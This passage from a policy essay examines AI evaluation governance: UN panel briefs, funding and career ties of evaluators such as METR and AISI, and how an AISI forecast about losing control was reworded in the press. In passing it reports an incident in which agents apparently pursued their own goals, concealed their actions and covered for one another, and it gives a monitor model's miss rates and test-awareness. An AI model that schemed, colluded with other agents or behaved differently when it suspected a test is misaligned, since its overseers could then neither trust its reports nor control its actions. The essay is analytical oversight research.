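Both panels have tried to fill the gaps with shorter publications. Bengio's team issued two "key updates" in October and November 2025, between the first and second editions of its full report. The UN panel can publish "thematic briefs" when it thinks they are needed, though the Council on Foreign Relations notes that these get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

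The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, on the Hugging Face attack, on 21 September 2026, ten weeks after the end of the period METR had investigated and one day before the new releases from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is fast for a group of 40 people from every region. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* page describes the brief as an "advance unedited version" that the panel will update. The members gave no probability that humans would lose control of AI and made no recommendations. They concluded only that stopping the agents involved did not show that people could keep control of more capable ones.

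The panel used stronger language in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), where it offered two interpretations of the incident. The first was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The second, which the panel called "more insidious and grave", was that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The panel also declared that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a sweeping conclusion to draw from an unedited brief.

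Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel focused on the wrong reading of the incident and presented a company's poor security as a mystery about machines. They also ask why it chose this incident for its first brief. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, taking a harmful shortcut because they had a fixed goal and no legitimate way to reach it. They criticise the brief for describing agents as "willingly" making sacrifices for one another, despite a note that such words do not imply humanlike minds. They would prefer the panel to emphasise legal liability, which does not depend on contested predictions of catastrophe.

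Their complaint about the choice of subject is fair. A panel that weighs all the evidence still has to decide which question to ask first, and no review of the draft can correct that choice. They are less persuasive when they treat misalignment and corporate negligence as rival explanations. OpenAI could have had weak security and also trained agents that behaved in ways it did not intend, and a regulator would want to fix both.

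The brief also shows how little a panel can add when nearly all the evidence comes from the same few places. Its members drew on wider research, but for the incident itself they relied on disclosures by the two companies and on METR's investigation, which had limits of its own. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate some quantity with the same typical error, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

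*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With 40 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. The members can still notice different flaws in the same document, since they include specialists in law, medicine and engineering, but their number should not reassure anyone that the facts are right.

Interim updates are a partial remedy. They work well when a single event overturns an earlier finding and the basic facts are public. But if the panel tried to comment on every model, its members would have no time to check anything and would end up repeating the developers' system cards.

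A panel could also state in advance what would overturn each of its main findings, much as the STREAM standard asks developers to do for their tests. In February, Bengio and colleagues could have added that one unaided attack on a real company would overturn their finding about autonomous hacking. An official who read about the Hugging Face attack in July would then have known to stop relying on it, months before the next edition.

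## Whether payment, access and careers change what evaluators report

A panel can catch one evaluator's mistake by comparing several evaluators' reports, unless all the evaluators have the same reasons to be lenient toward a company. The people who test frontier models deal with the same few developers. Some accept money or free computing from these developers, outside testers need their permission to access an unreleased model, and many testers could earn more by working for them. Government testers also have reason to please ministers.

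### How a tie can influence an honest tester

The tester whose model failed all ten attempts could truthfully write either that she had found no evidence of danger or that she could not rule out a success rate of 26%. If she needs the company's goodwill, the reassuring summary will probably seem fairer to her, and she could defend it sincerely. Because both summaries are true, checking reports for false statements would miss most of this bias.

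Payment probably matters most before testing starts, because the developer that hires an evaluator decides how many days of testing to buy and which dangers the contract covers. The evaluator can then do excellent work without ever testing for a danger the developer left out.

Dependence on future access is more likely to affect wording and omissions. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, admitted that worry about future invitations had influenced some of their judgement calls. A company's right to block a report can have a similar effect even if the company never uses it, because writers may soften sentences before they send the draft. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the team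 made only minor changes after its comments, but a list of a company's edits would not show whether writers had softened the draft beforehand. AISI also has to consider companies' goodwill, because they share models with it voluntarily.

Rules about an organisation's income don't address how hopes of a job influence individual evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that one of the evaluators on METR's October assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. It is hard to say which way that would have pushed the result, because METR's finding of faster progress was awkward for Anthropic's safety policy but investors could have taken it as good news. An evaluator may also impress a future employer by finding an embarrassing flaw.

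Political loyalty can determine what a government institute tests and publishes. An institute could test a foreign rival's models thoroughly, report every score accurately, and publish nothing about domestic models that its staff find more worrying. CAISI's staff, who have been asked to report informally to the White House, could guess which findings were welcome without an explicit order.

Nobody seems to have measured how much payment, access or career ties change what AI evaluators report. Researchers have measured similar effects in pollution audits, drug trials and the committees that advise America's drug regulator.

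### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an auditor every year. The auditor measured pollution in three seasons and sent the results to the factory and the state regulator.

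Auditors already needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Typical prices were well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably did not take them.

The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose half of those in each region for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

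- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- A technical agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

The agency also repeated some measurements at factories that had kept the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often putting them just below it. Under the new system, that share fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Factories in the new system then cut their pollution, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones.

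Some auditors worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' reports under the two systems, the improvement remained. These auditors reported more truthfully when the factory no longer chose or paid them and somebody might check their work, so the new system did not succeed merely by attracting more honest auditors.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The researchers found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They cautioned that the results might not apply to other industries.

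The size of the effect in Gujarat almost certainly doesn't apply to AI testing. Auditors there competed on price in a market where everyone expected bad reports, whereas METR takes no fee and puts its staff's names on published work. Pollution measurements are also simpler to repeat, because a second team can return to the same chimney. A second team could rerun a hacking test if the developer kept the same version of the model available, but no technical agency can measure whether a model "may" have crossed a threshold.

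Letting a company choose its own auditor is also a problem for capability evaluations, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators disagree about how to interpret borderline results, and each independently has a 50% chance of writing a reassuring report on a model. A developer that can predict their views has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5^3) of finding at least one who would write a reassuring report. If somebody else picked the evaluator at random, the chance of a reassuring report would be 50%, though the public would see one honest report in either case.

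### Drug trials and the experts who vote on drugs

Medicine has much more evidence, though most of it comes from comparing existing studies rather than from experiments. The standard source is a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. The review combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials by who had paid for them, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

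Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by a drug or device maker were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Yet the sponsored studies did about as well on most standard checks of method, and somewhat better at keeping participants and staff from knowing who received which treatment.

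A company can influence a result in ways that those checks don't cover. For example, it might compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival, or choose an outcome on which the drug is likely to do well. A less suspicious explanation is that companies pay for large trials only when they already have good reason to think a drug works. The review can't separate these explanations, so its figures don't directly measure bias.

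*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found a similar pattern. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of trials with mixed funding. The most cited trials are an unusual sample, because successful treatments attract attention.

Testing an AI model for danger is most like looking for a drug's side effects, where the evidence on sponsorship is weaker. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier Cochrane review, based on 48 papers, found that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms. By 2017 the estimate had become very uncertain. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to have favourable results on harms, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true effect could go in either direction.

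There is still reason to expect a larger problem in AI. A company that wants to prove its drug works needs a trial big enough to detect the benefit, so it has some incentive to be rigorous. A developer that wants to show its model is harmless benefits from a weak test, which makes it easier to report "no evidence" of danger. Developers also want to advertise their models' capabilities, so they have some reason to test hard, particularly in areas such as cybersecurity where customers want the same skills. They have much less reason to test hard for capabilities related to biological weapons.

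The drug trials are a better guide to developers' own tests than to METR's, because the sponsor usually designs the trial. For expert panels, the best comparison is a 2014 study by Genevieve Pham-Kanter in the *Milbank Quarterly*. She analysed the votes of nearly 1,400 members of the advisory committees that helped the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assess drugs between 1997 and 2011.

| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with members without ties |
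|---|---|
| Only to the drug's sponsor | 1.49 times |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | No significant difference |
| A seat on the advisory board of the sponsor alone | 4.97 times |

If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the drug, a member with ties only to the sponsor would have a 60% chance, and one who sat on the sponsor's advisory board would have an 83% chance. These ties were not assigned at random, and a company may invite experts onto its board because they already like its drugs, so the money did not necessarily change their votes.

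The second row suggests that an evaluator that works with several developers may be safer than one that depends on a single company. But an evaluator with ties to every developer could treat them all fairly and still be too gentle with the whole industry. Competing drug companies usually benefit when a rival's product fails, whereas AI developers may all suffer if a frightening report about one of them leads to new laws.

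Ties can also be indirect. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) notes that the FDA has paid less attention to committee members who represent patients and consumers, some of whom are involved with groups that drug companies fund. Many AI evaluators likewise depend on donors who have invested in the companies being tested.

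### Who pays the evaluators now

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and AISI, and it also earns a little from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from frontier companies' employees. The policy used to be looser. In an older fundraising post (*elizabethbarnes's quick takes*), METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it was open to some donations from such employees, though not from senior decision-makers.

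METR accepts free use of developers' models. The free use for the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000, less than 1% of the around $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. METR could have paid for that use itself, so free use probably gives developers less influence than their control over access to unreleased models and internal documents, which donors can't buy for METR.

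Donors may have interests too. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. He has also spent years warning about the dangers of AI, so it isn't obvious which way he would push an evaluator, if he tried to influence one at all. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1, the common standard for outside evaluations, lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

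METR's funding from AISI creates a more immediate problem, because if METR takes part in the planned review of AISI's July incident, it will be judging one of its donors. METR may well be the most competent group for the job, but the report would be more convincing if a second reviewer with no money from AISI also signed it.

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has supported both Apollo Research and SecureBio. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic, which uses SecureBio as one of its evaluators. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI. Such work can give an evaluator valuable knowledge of a company's models, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

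Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more direct tie to Anthropic, which named it in September 2026 as the first outside firm to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture was already the biggest user of Anthropic's coding tool. As in Gujarat's old system, the company being evaluated chose the evaluator and pays it. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but said that neither existed yet.

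METR has had a similar position inside Anthropic since October, but without the fee. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic gave up its veto over their publications but can still demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

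These terms are much better than those for the August risk report. In September, before Anthropic announced them, Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that embedding METR in the company would not create a meaningful check, because Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it granted. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have to step aside. The objection about authority still applies under the new terms, since METR cannot make Anthropic do anything. But METR has published findings that Anthropic's arguments were inadequate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic controls it.

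Staff also move between developers and the organisations that test them. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist, and Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, went the other way and joined Anthropic in 2025. These moves bring expertise to government, but they also show testers that a developer might be their next employer.

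AEF-1 covers only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on a report that assessed OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his previous job at OpenAI. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

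### Matt Clifford, Anthropic and ARIA

Britain had a public argument about this in September 2026. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious science, much of it related to AI. He had also advised the Prime Minister on AI and helped build the taskforce that became AISI. On 2 September he announced that he was joining Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America and would continue to chair ARIA.

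Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had carried out. She also asked whether it would ever consider a conflict too significant to manage through recusal, where a person steps back from the relevant decisions.

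Clifford decided on 6 September to resign from ARIA, saying he didn't want his new job to become a distraction. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that nobody had alleged impropriety. But ARIA was a customer of Anthropic, so he would have chaired a public agency while working for one of its suppliers.

The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), replied on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed in August that he would recuse himself from decisions that might benefit Anthropic. After he resigned, they let him stay until 6 November under stricter rules. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time, and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald said he was confident in the measures and asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the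 process. He did not say when a conflict would be too serious for recusal to be enough.

The episode shows the limits of recusal, though it isn't evidence of biased evaluations, because ARIA doesn't test models for ministers. Clifford was supposed to avoid decisions that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that disproportionately helped Anthropic. An agency that funds a lot of AI research makes many such decisions, and its chair can't avoid them all and still do his job. For two months, the interim rules also denied ARIA the chance of a partnership with a leading developer.

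### Which remedies would help

AEF-1 should require disclosure of recent jobs, job offers and donors' investments, which takes little effort. But disclosure does not remove bias. Lundh and colleagues found differences between sponsored drug trials and other trials, even though most trial reports already name their funders. A minister who reads that an evaluator was in job talks with a developer also cannot know how much to discount the report. Disclosure helps mostly by letting other people investigate, since nobody could have compared the sponsored trials with the rest without it.

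Recusal works better for one member of a team than for the head of an organisation. According to Bak-Coleman, American heart associations let an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. METR could similarly let an evaluator who is in job talks contribute technical work while colleagues write the conclusions. That would keep the evaluator's expertise and limit their influence, though they could still sway those colleagues.

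Under pooled funding, developers or governments would pay into a common fund, which would pay the evaluators. This would fix the main problem with Accenture's contract, but it would do little for METR, which already refuses companies' money. An evaluator paid from the fund would still need the developer to give it access.

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing the most sympathetic evaluator. It would require a regulator that can tell companies which evaluators to admit, and enough qualified evaluators to choose from. If only two groups can run a demanding biology test, choosing between them at random offers little protection. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends accrediting evaluators and brokering relationships between them and AI companies. Accreditation could increase the number of qualified evaluators, and the broker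 could assign them at random.

Repeat checks are the most promising of these remedies for scored tests. If a second team repeated a random 20% of evaluations, a group that did ten would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one repeated. Neither the group nor the developer would know in advance which evaluations would be chosen. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model available for a few months and give the second team the same access as the first.

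Secrecy makes judgements based on internal documents hard to check. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's October assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), under the same title, replied that day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential disclosure would address the company's worry about helping competitors, provided the committee could keep the contents secret, but MPs could not repeat METR's analysis. A second technical team would be more useful, and Anthropic could give it the same laptops and office space that it gives METR.

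The most serious objection to strict rules is that they could exclude the few people who can do the work. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire researchers who might otherwise work for frontier developers, and compete with those companies on pay. If METR turned away everyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years, it would lose some of the people best able to notice when a company's explanation makes no sense. A ban on owning shares in the company under test would exclude far fewer people, since an evaluator can sell the shares. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) already lists such a ban as a condition of independence.

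The Gujarat case suggests that the objection applies mainly to rules about who may be an evaluator. The regulator there got much more truthful reports without finding new auditors. Britain could likewise let METR and AISI keep their former OpenAI staff, while an outside body chose who examined each model and sent a second team to repeat some of the tests.

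## How wording changes between the test report and the headline

Even an evaluator independent of any company loses control of her findings once other people retell them. A press officer shortens a paragraph, a minister adds a phrase, and a headline writer has room for about ten words. The meaning can change without any of them intending to mislead. AISI's November letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, is a good example because the original became public the same afternoon he spoke about it.

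### What the directors wrote

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, dated their four-page letter 29 November. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes the sentence that travelled furthest. It has four parts:

- a statement of confidence ("We believe, though remain highly uncertain");
- a condition ("on the current course");
- a possibility (AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them");
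- a consequence with its own hedge ("potentially significant consequences for harm").

This is a forecast that no test could have produced directly. Other parts of the letter rest on measurements or describe the state of the evidence. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the main test finding, and *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes more of what the directors wrote about safety.

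| Claim in the letter | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February in under five | AISI's tests |
| Companies are using AI to build their next models, and this seems to be speeding up development | Evidence about the companies' work |
| Nobody knows how to make a model act consistently as its developers intend | A judgement about the science |
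| No reliable evidence shows that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems | A judgement about missing evidence |
| Capabilities could advance faster than oversight | A forecast |
| Clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may arrive only once it is under way | A forecast |

The test finding is striking because a length that doubles every five months grows about 5.3 times in a year, compared with about 2.8 times for one that doubles every eight months. But the finding concerns hacking, and nobody can infer a loss of human control from it.

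To get from one to the other, the directors also had to argue that AI systems could do more and more of the work of developing AI, and that this work could speed up, while people become less able to monitor those systems. There is some evidence for both claims. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and AISI published its own evidence on monitoring three days after the date of the letter. But AISI also acknowledged, in a primer released the same day as the letter, that there are reasons progress might slow.

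The directors also made their central sentence hard to summarise. "Could" means only that something is possible, so strictly they were highly uncertain whether something was possible. They gave no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether they had a 5% or a 50% chance in mind. Even so, a summary that leaves out "highly uncertain" removes the clearest sign of doubt.

### What Burnham told MPs and what his office published

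On 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees. According to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, he read the sentence aloud with every hedge in place and credited it to AISI. He introduced it as "the conclusion they reached", which is a little firmer than a belief held with great uncertainty. He also told the MPs that it was not "all doom".

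His press office was less careful. The release that accompanied his appearance, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), does not include the words "highly uncertain". The body of the release is still tentative, reporting him as saying that "it looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI development involves little or no human input. But in the passage written for journalists to quote, the wording is "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The remaining hedge in that passage is about what future systems could do, not whether the tipping point is near.

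The source changed as well. Burnham's office attributed his view to conversations with AISI and with the leaders of AI companies, two of whom he had spoken to that weekend. A reader of the release can't tell which parts came from government testers and which came from executives, who have a commercial interest.

Burnham went further in front of the MPs than his press office did. "We're at the tipping point," he said, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. So there were three versions in one day: the world could be approaching the tipping point, was approaching it, or had reached it. Two days later, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) opened with the third.

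Burnham went further than the press release in describing a recent cyberattack against the Department for Work and Pensions. The release said that investigations were continuing and that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" the use of AI tools, but Burnham told MPs that AI tools had enabled it. Self wrote that Burnham had "confirmed" this, and Woollacott called the attack "AI-fuelled". The attack was also a misleading illustration of the forecast, because criminals who use AI tools are a different problem from AI systems that nobody can control. Many people read about both in the same article.

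### What reached the headlines

Some journalists had little chance to check the original. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) first appeared at 2.58pm, before the government put the press release online at 3.14pm and the letter at 3.24pm. By the next day, Fischer-Nielsen's *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (2026) had brought the story to Denmark, and the summary site AIAIAI.FYI had rewritten the Reuters story as *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026).

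| Report | Prominent wording | What happened to the message |
|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times | AI "could outpace human control" | Possibility kept; doubt, condition and AISI's name moved to the body |
| PoliticsHome | AI "could grow faster than we can control it" | Possibility kept; Burnham replaces AISI as the source |
| Self | AI is nearing a "dangerous tipping point" | The release's phrase replaces the letter's; the full sentence appears lower down |
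| ABC News | AI is "in danger of speeding beyond human control" | "Highly uncertain" becomes "not certain"; condition kept in the body |
| Woollacott | AI "could soon operate without human control" | "Soon" added; a claim about oversight becomes one about how AI operates |
| Faisal | AI "is outpacing human oversight" | Possibility becomes fact; the full sentence appears lower down |
| Fischer-Nielsen | The people behind AI risk losing control | Possibility kept; doubt and condition lost |
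| AIAIAI.FYI | Self-improvement "has sped up sharply" | A prospect becomes a present finding |

Most of these headlines are fair for their length. "Could" is short, and five of the eight reports kept it or something close to it. No headline included "highly uncertain" or "on the current course". The second omission probably matters more to a minister, because the phrase implies that a change of course might change the outcome.

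Small wording changes in the body of a story can matter more than a missing hedge in the headline. The Associated Press reported that AISI believed its forecast "though is not certain". Someone who is 95% sure is also "not certain", so the phrase makes AISI sound close to convinced, which "highly uncertain" would not.

The wire services also disagreed about who said that fully automated AI development "has come a lot closer in recent months". Reuters credited the letter, and the Associated Press credited Burnham. Readers need to know whose judgement it is because they might reasonably give more weight to a testing institute than to a politician with a summit to promote, or the reverse if they distrust the institute.

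AIAIAI.FYI's version changed the definition of "recursive self-improvement" in a way readers could easily miss. AISI uses the term for the full automation of AI development, but the summary site defined it as AI systems helping to improve themselves, which has been happening for some time. The site could reasonably report that this process has accelerated, but full automation has not begun.

Faisal's headline is partly excusable. Eleven days before the letter, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had stated in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), in the present tense and without hedging, that the most capable models "are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". Someone who had read their report could easily have taken the letter as confirmation, although managing current risks is a different matter from controlling future systems. The strong version of the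 claim was already circulating, so the journalists who retold the letter did not invent it.

### How readers understand likelihood words

One letter can't show how often wording goes wrong, but researchers have studied the same problem in climate science and medicine. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) tested how readers interpret the likelihood words that the IPCC defines as probability ranges. They asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probability the writers had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and some saw a numerical range next to the word.

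The volunteers took "very likely" to mean something less probable than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" to mean something more probable. Their answers also varied widely, partly according to their existing views on climate change. Including numbers in the sentence brought the answers closer to the official definitions, whatever their views. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues reported the same pattern in a larger study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages.

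If people read reports about AI in the same way, a panel that writes "very unlikely" to reassure the public may leave it more worried than the evidence justifies, while "very likely" may worry it too little. The result also suggests that a number in the sentence helps readers more than a glossary at the back of the report. Numbers only partly solve the problem, though, because many people gave estimates outside the range even when it was in front of them. The AISI letter depends on the word "could", which has no defined range.

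### Press releases and the news that follows them

Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) examined where exaggeration in health news comes from. They checked 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities, and 668 news stories that followed, for claims that went beyond the original scientific papers.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not |
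|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers stronger than the paper's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect claimed from a mere correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results in animals applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists evidently added some exaggeration, but much of it was already in the universities' press releases. Sumner and colleagues also found little sign that exaggerated releases got more coverage.

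This influential study was not an experiment. Everyone may be tempted to overstate certain findings, in which case the press officer's wording would not have changed the journalist's. Rachel Adams and colleagues, including Sumner, tested whether press release wording affects news coverage in a trial published in 2019. They randomly assigned 312 press releases from nine press offices to receive suggested changes or none. Some changes aligned the headline and main claim with the evidence, and others added an explicit warning that a correlation does not prove a cause.

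Press officers did not always use the researchers' suggestions, which weakened the trial. News stories carried a warning 15% of the time when the researchers had suggested one and 10% of the time otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was much clearer when releases were grouped by whether they actually contained a warning (20% compared with none), but that comparison was not randomized. When the press release's headline matched the evidence, 60% of news headlines did too, compared with 32% when it didn't. Cautious releases got about as much coverage as the others.

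Even when a press officer included a separate warning, only 20% of stories repeated it. Journalists kept the caution more often when it was part of the headline or main claim, because repeating the claim then meant repeating the caution. By that standard, Burnham's office put its caution in the wrong place. The tentative language was in the body of the release and the tipping point was in the quotation, which Self's headline picked up within the hour.

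### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Press officers sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that people will stop believing the source. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration. Some saw the figure alone, some with a numerical range, and some with a verbal statement that it was uncertain.

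People noticed the uncertainty when they were told about it. Their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers had expressed the uncertainty in words. Giving a numerical range reduced trust little or not at all. An institute that writes "highly uncertain" may therefore lose a little trust that it could keep by writing "between 20% and 60%".

The evidence from van der Bles and colleagues is good for figures that describe the present or recent past, so it applies well to AISI's doubling times. It applies less well to the directors' forecast, because people may treat a wide range for a future catastrophe as a sign that nobody knows anything. The study also didn't test what happens when opponents exploit the doubt, as they will when a minister quotes an uncertain forecast in Parliament.

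### A hypothesis about lost limits

Each of these studies covers a single step, either from a sentence to a reader or from a press release to a story. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, September 2026) proposes an account of the whole sequence. It is about research reports written by generative AI in the humanities, but the reasoning also applies to test results.

Jing starts from what he calls an evaluation contract. Every evaluation is valid only for certain materials, tasks and scoring rules, it permits only certain inferences, and it should specify what would count as failure. A pass under those terms is a local pass. "Standing substitution" occurs when a later paper, platform or announcement treats a genuine local pass as enough to support a bigger claim. Jing sets strict conditions for using the term:

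- the original evaluation was sound;
- the later claim is stronger;
- the later claim depends mainly on that evaluation;
- nobody has added new evidence to match;
- the original limits no longer restrain the claim.

If somebody has added the necessary evidence and argument, the stronger claim is legitimate.

Woollacott's article comes close to meeting the conditions. She describes the letter as "research" on which Burnham based his warning about AI that builds itself, and the finding she reports from it is the doubling time for cyber tasks. A sound measurement of hacking therefore appears to support a headline about human control. The article doesn't fully meet the conditions because the directors did offer an argument connecting the two, but it reports the number without that argument.

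AISI's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra could be distorted in the same way. Faisal reports that the model missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could also see the written reasoning. He adds that the model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. Models that suspect a test may behave differently in ordinary use, which limits what readers can conclude from the first two figures. A writer who quoted only the 19% would be accurate but would still mislead readers.

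Jing presents no data and describes the argument as conceptual, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. A more ordinary explanation, that writers are short of space and cut whatever seems least interesting, predicts much the same thing. Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by following a few hundred evaluations from the technical report to the news and recording which limits disappear at each step. Long articles should keep the limits if space is the main cause, but drop them if Jing is right, because their writers will regard the matter as settled.

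### Keeping the limits in a summary

The best-supported habit in summarizing results is to put a number next to any word that expresses likelihood, in the same sentence. The trial by Adams and colleagues gives some reason to build the caution into the main claim and the headline instead of adding a warning further down. Two other habits rest more on reasoning than on experiments. A summary should label forecasts as forecasts, and it should specify what the testers did not test, because later writers cannot recover that information for themselves.

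Applied to the sentence that Burnham read out, they might produce this:

> If companies and governments stay on their current course, we estimate a 20% to 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be advancing faster than people can oversee it. This estimate is a forecast. Our tests show AI completing longer hacking tasks, but they did not measure whether people could keep control of systems that build their own successors.

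The percentages, the date and the description of what AISI left untested are invented, and the directors would have to supply their own. The rewritten version is more than twice as long, but each sentence can stand alone. The condition comes first, so anyone who quotes the opening must either include it or deliberately cut it. The range replaces "could" because it is more precise.

One objection to giving numbers is that they would be guesses, and that some newspaper would print "60% chance of losing control of AI". A newspaper probably would, but readers could at least compare that headline with the original sentence and see which end of the range the editor had chosen, which they can't do with "could". The objection is stronger if the directors have no range in mind. They should then write that they cannot put a number on the forecast, which would tell Burnham more than "highly uncertain"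 does.

AISI could also write the short version itself, since somebody else will if it doesn't. "AI could outpace oversight on current course, say 'highly uncertain' testers" is eleven words long, about the length of the headlines that appeared. It is clumsy, and an editor might well change it, but the editor would be starting from a cautious draft. Publishing the letter before the Prime Minister spoke, instead of 26 minutes after the first story, would have given reporters time to compare it with the Prime Minister's remarks.

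## Whether those who interpret the results should also recommend action

A minister who reads an accurate, fully hedged summary must still decide what to do, and may well ask whoever wrote it for advice. Existing intermediaries differ on whether to give it. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no specific policy recommendations, while the NCSC told organisations to install security fixes within hours after AISI's Zero Energy result.

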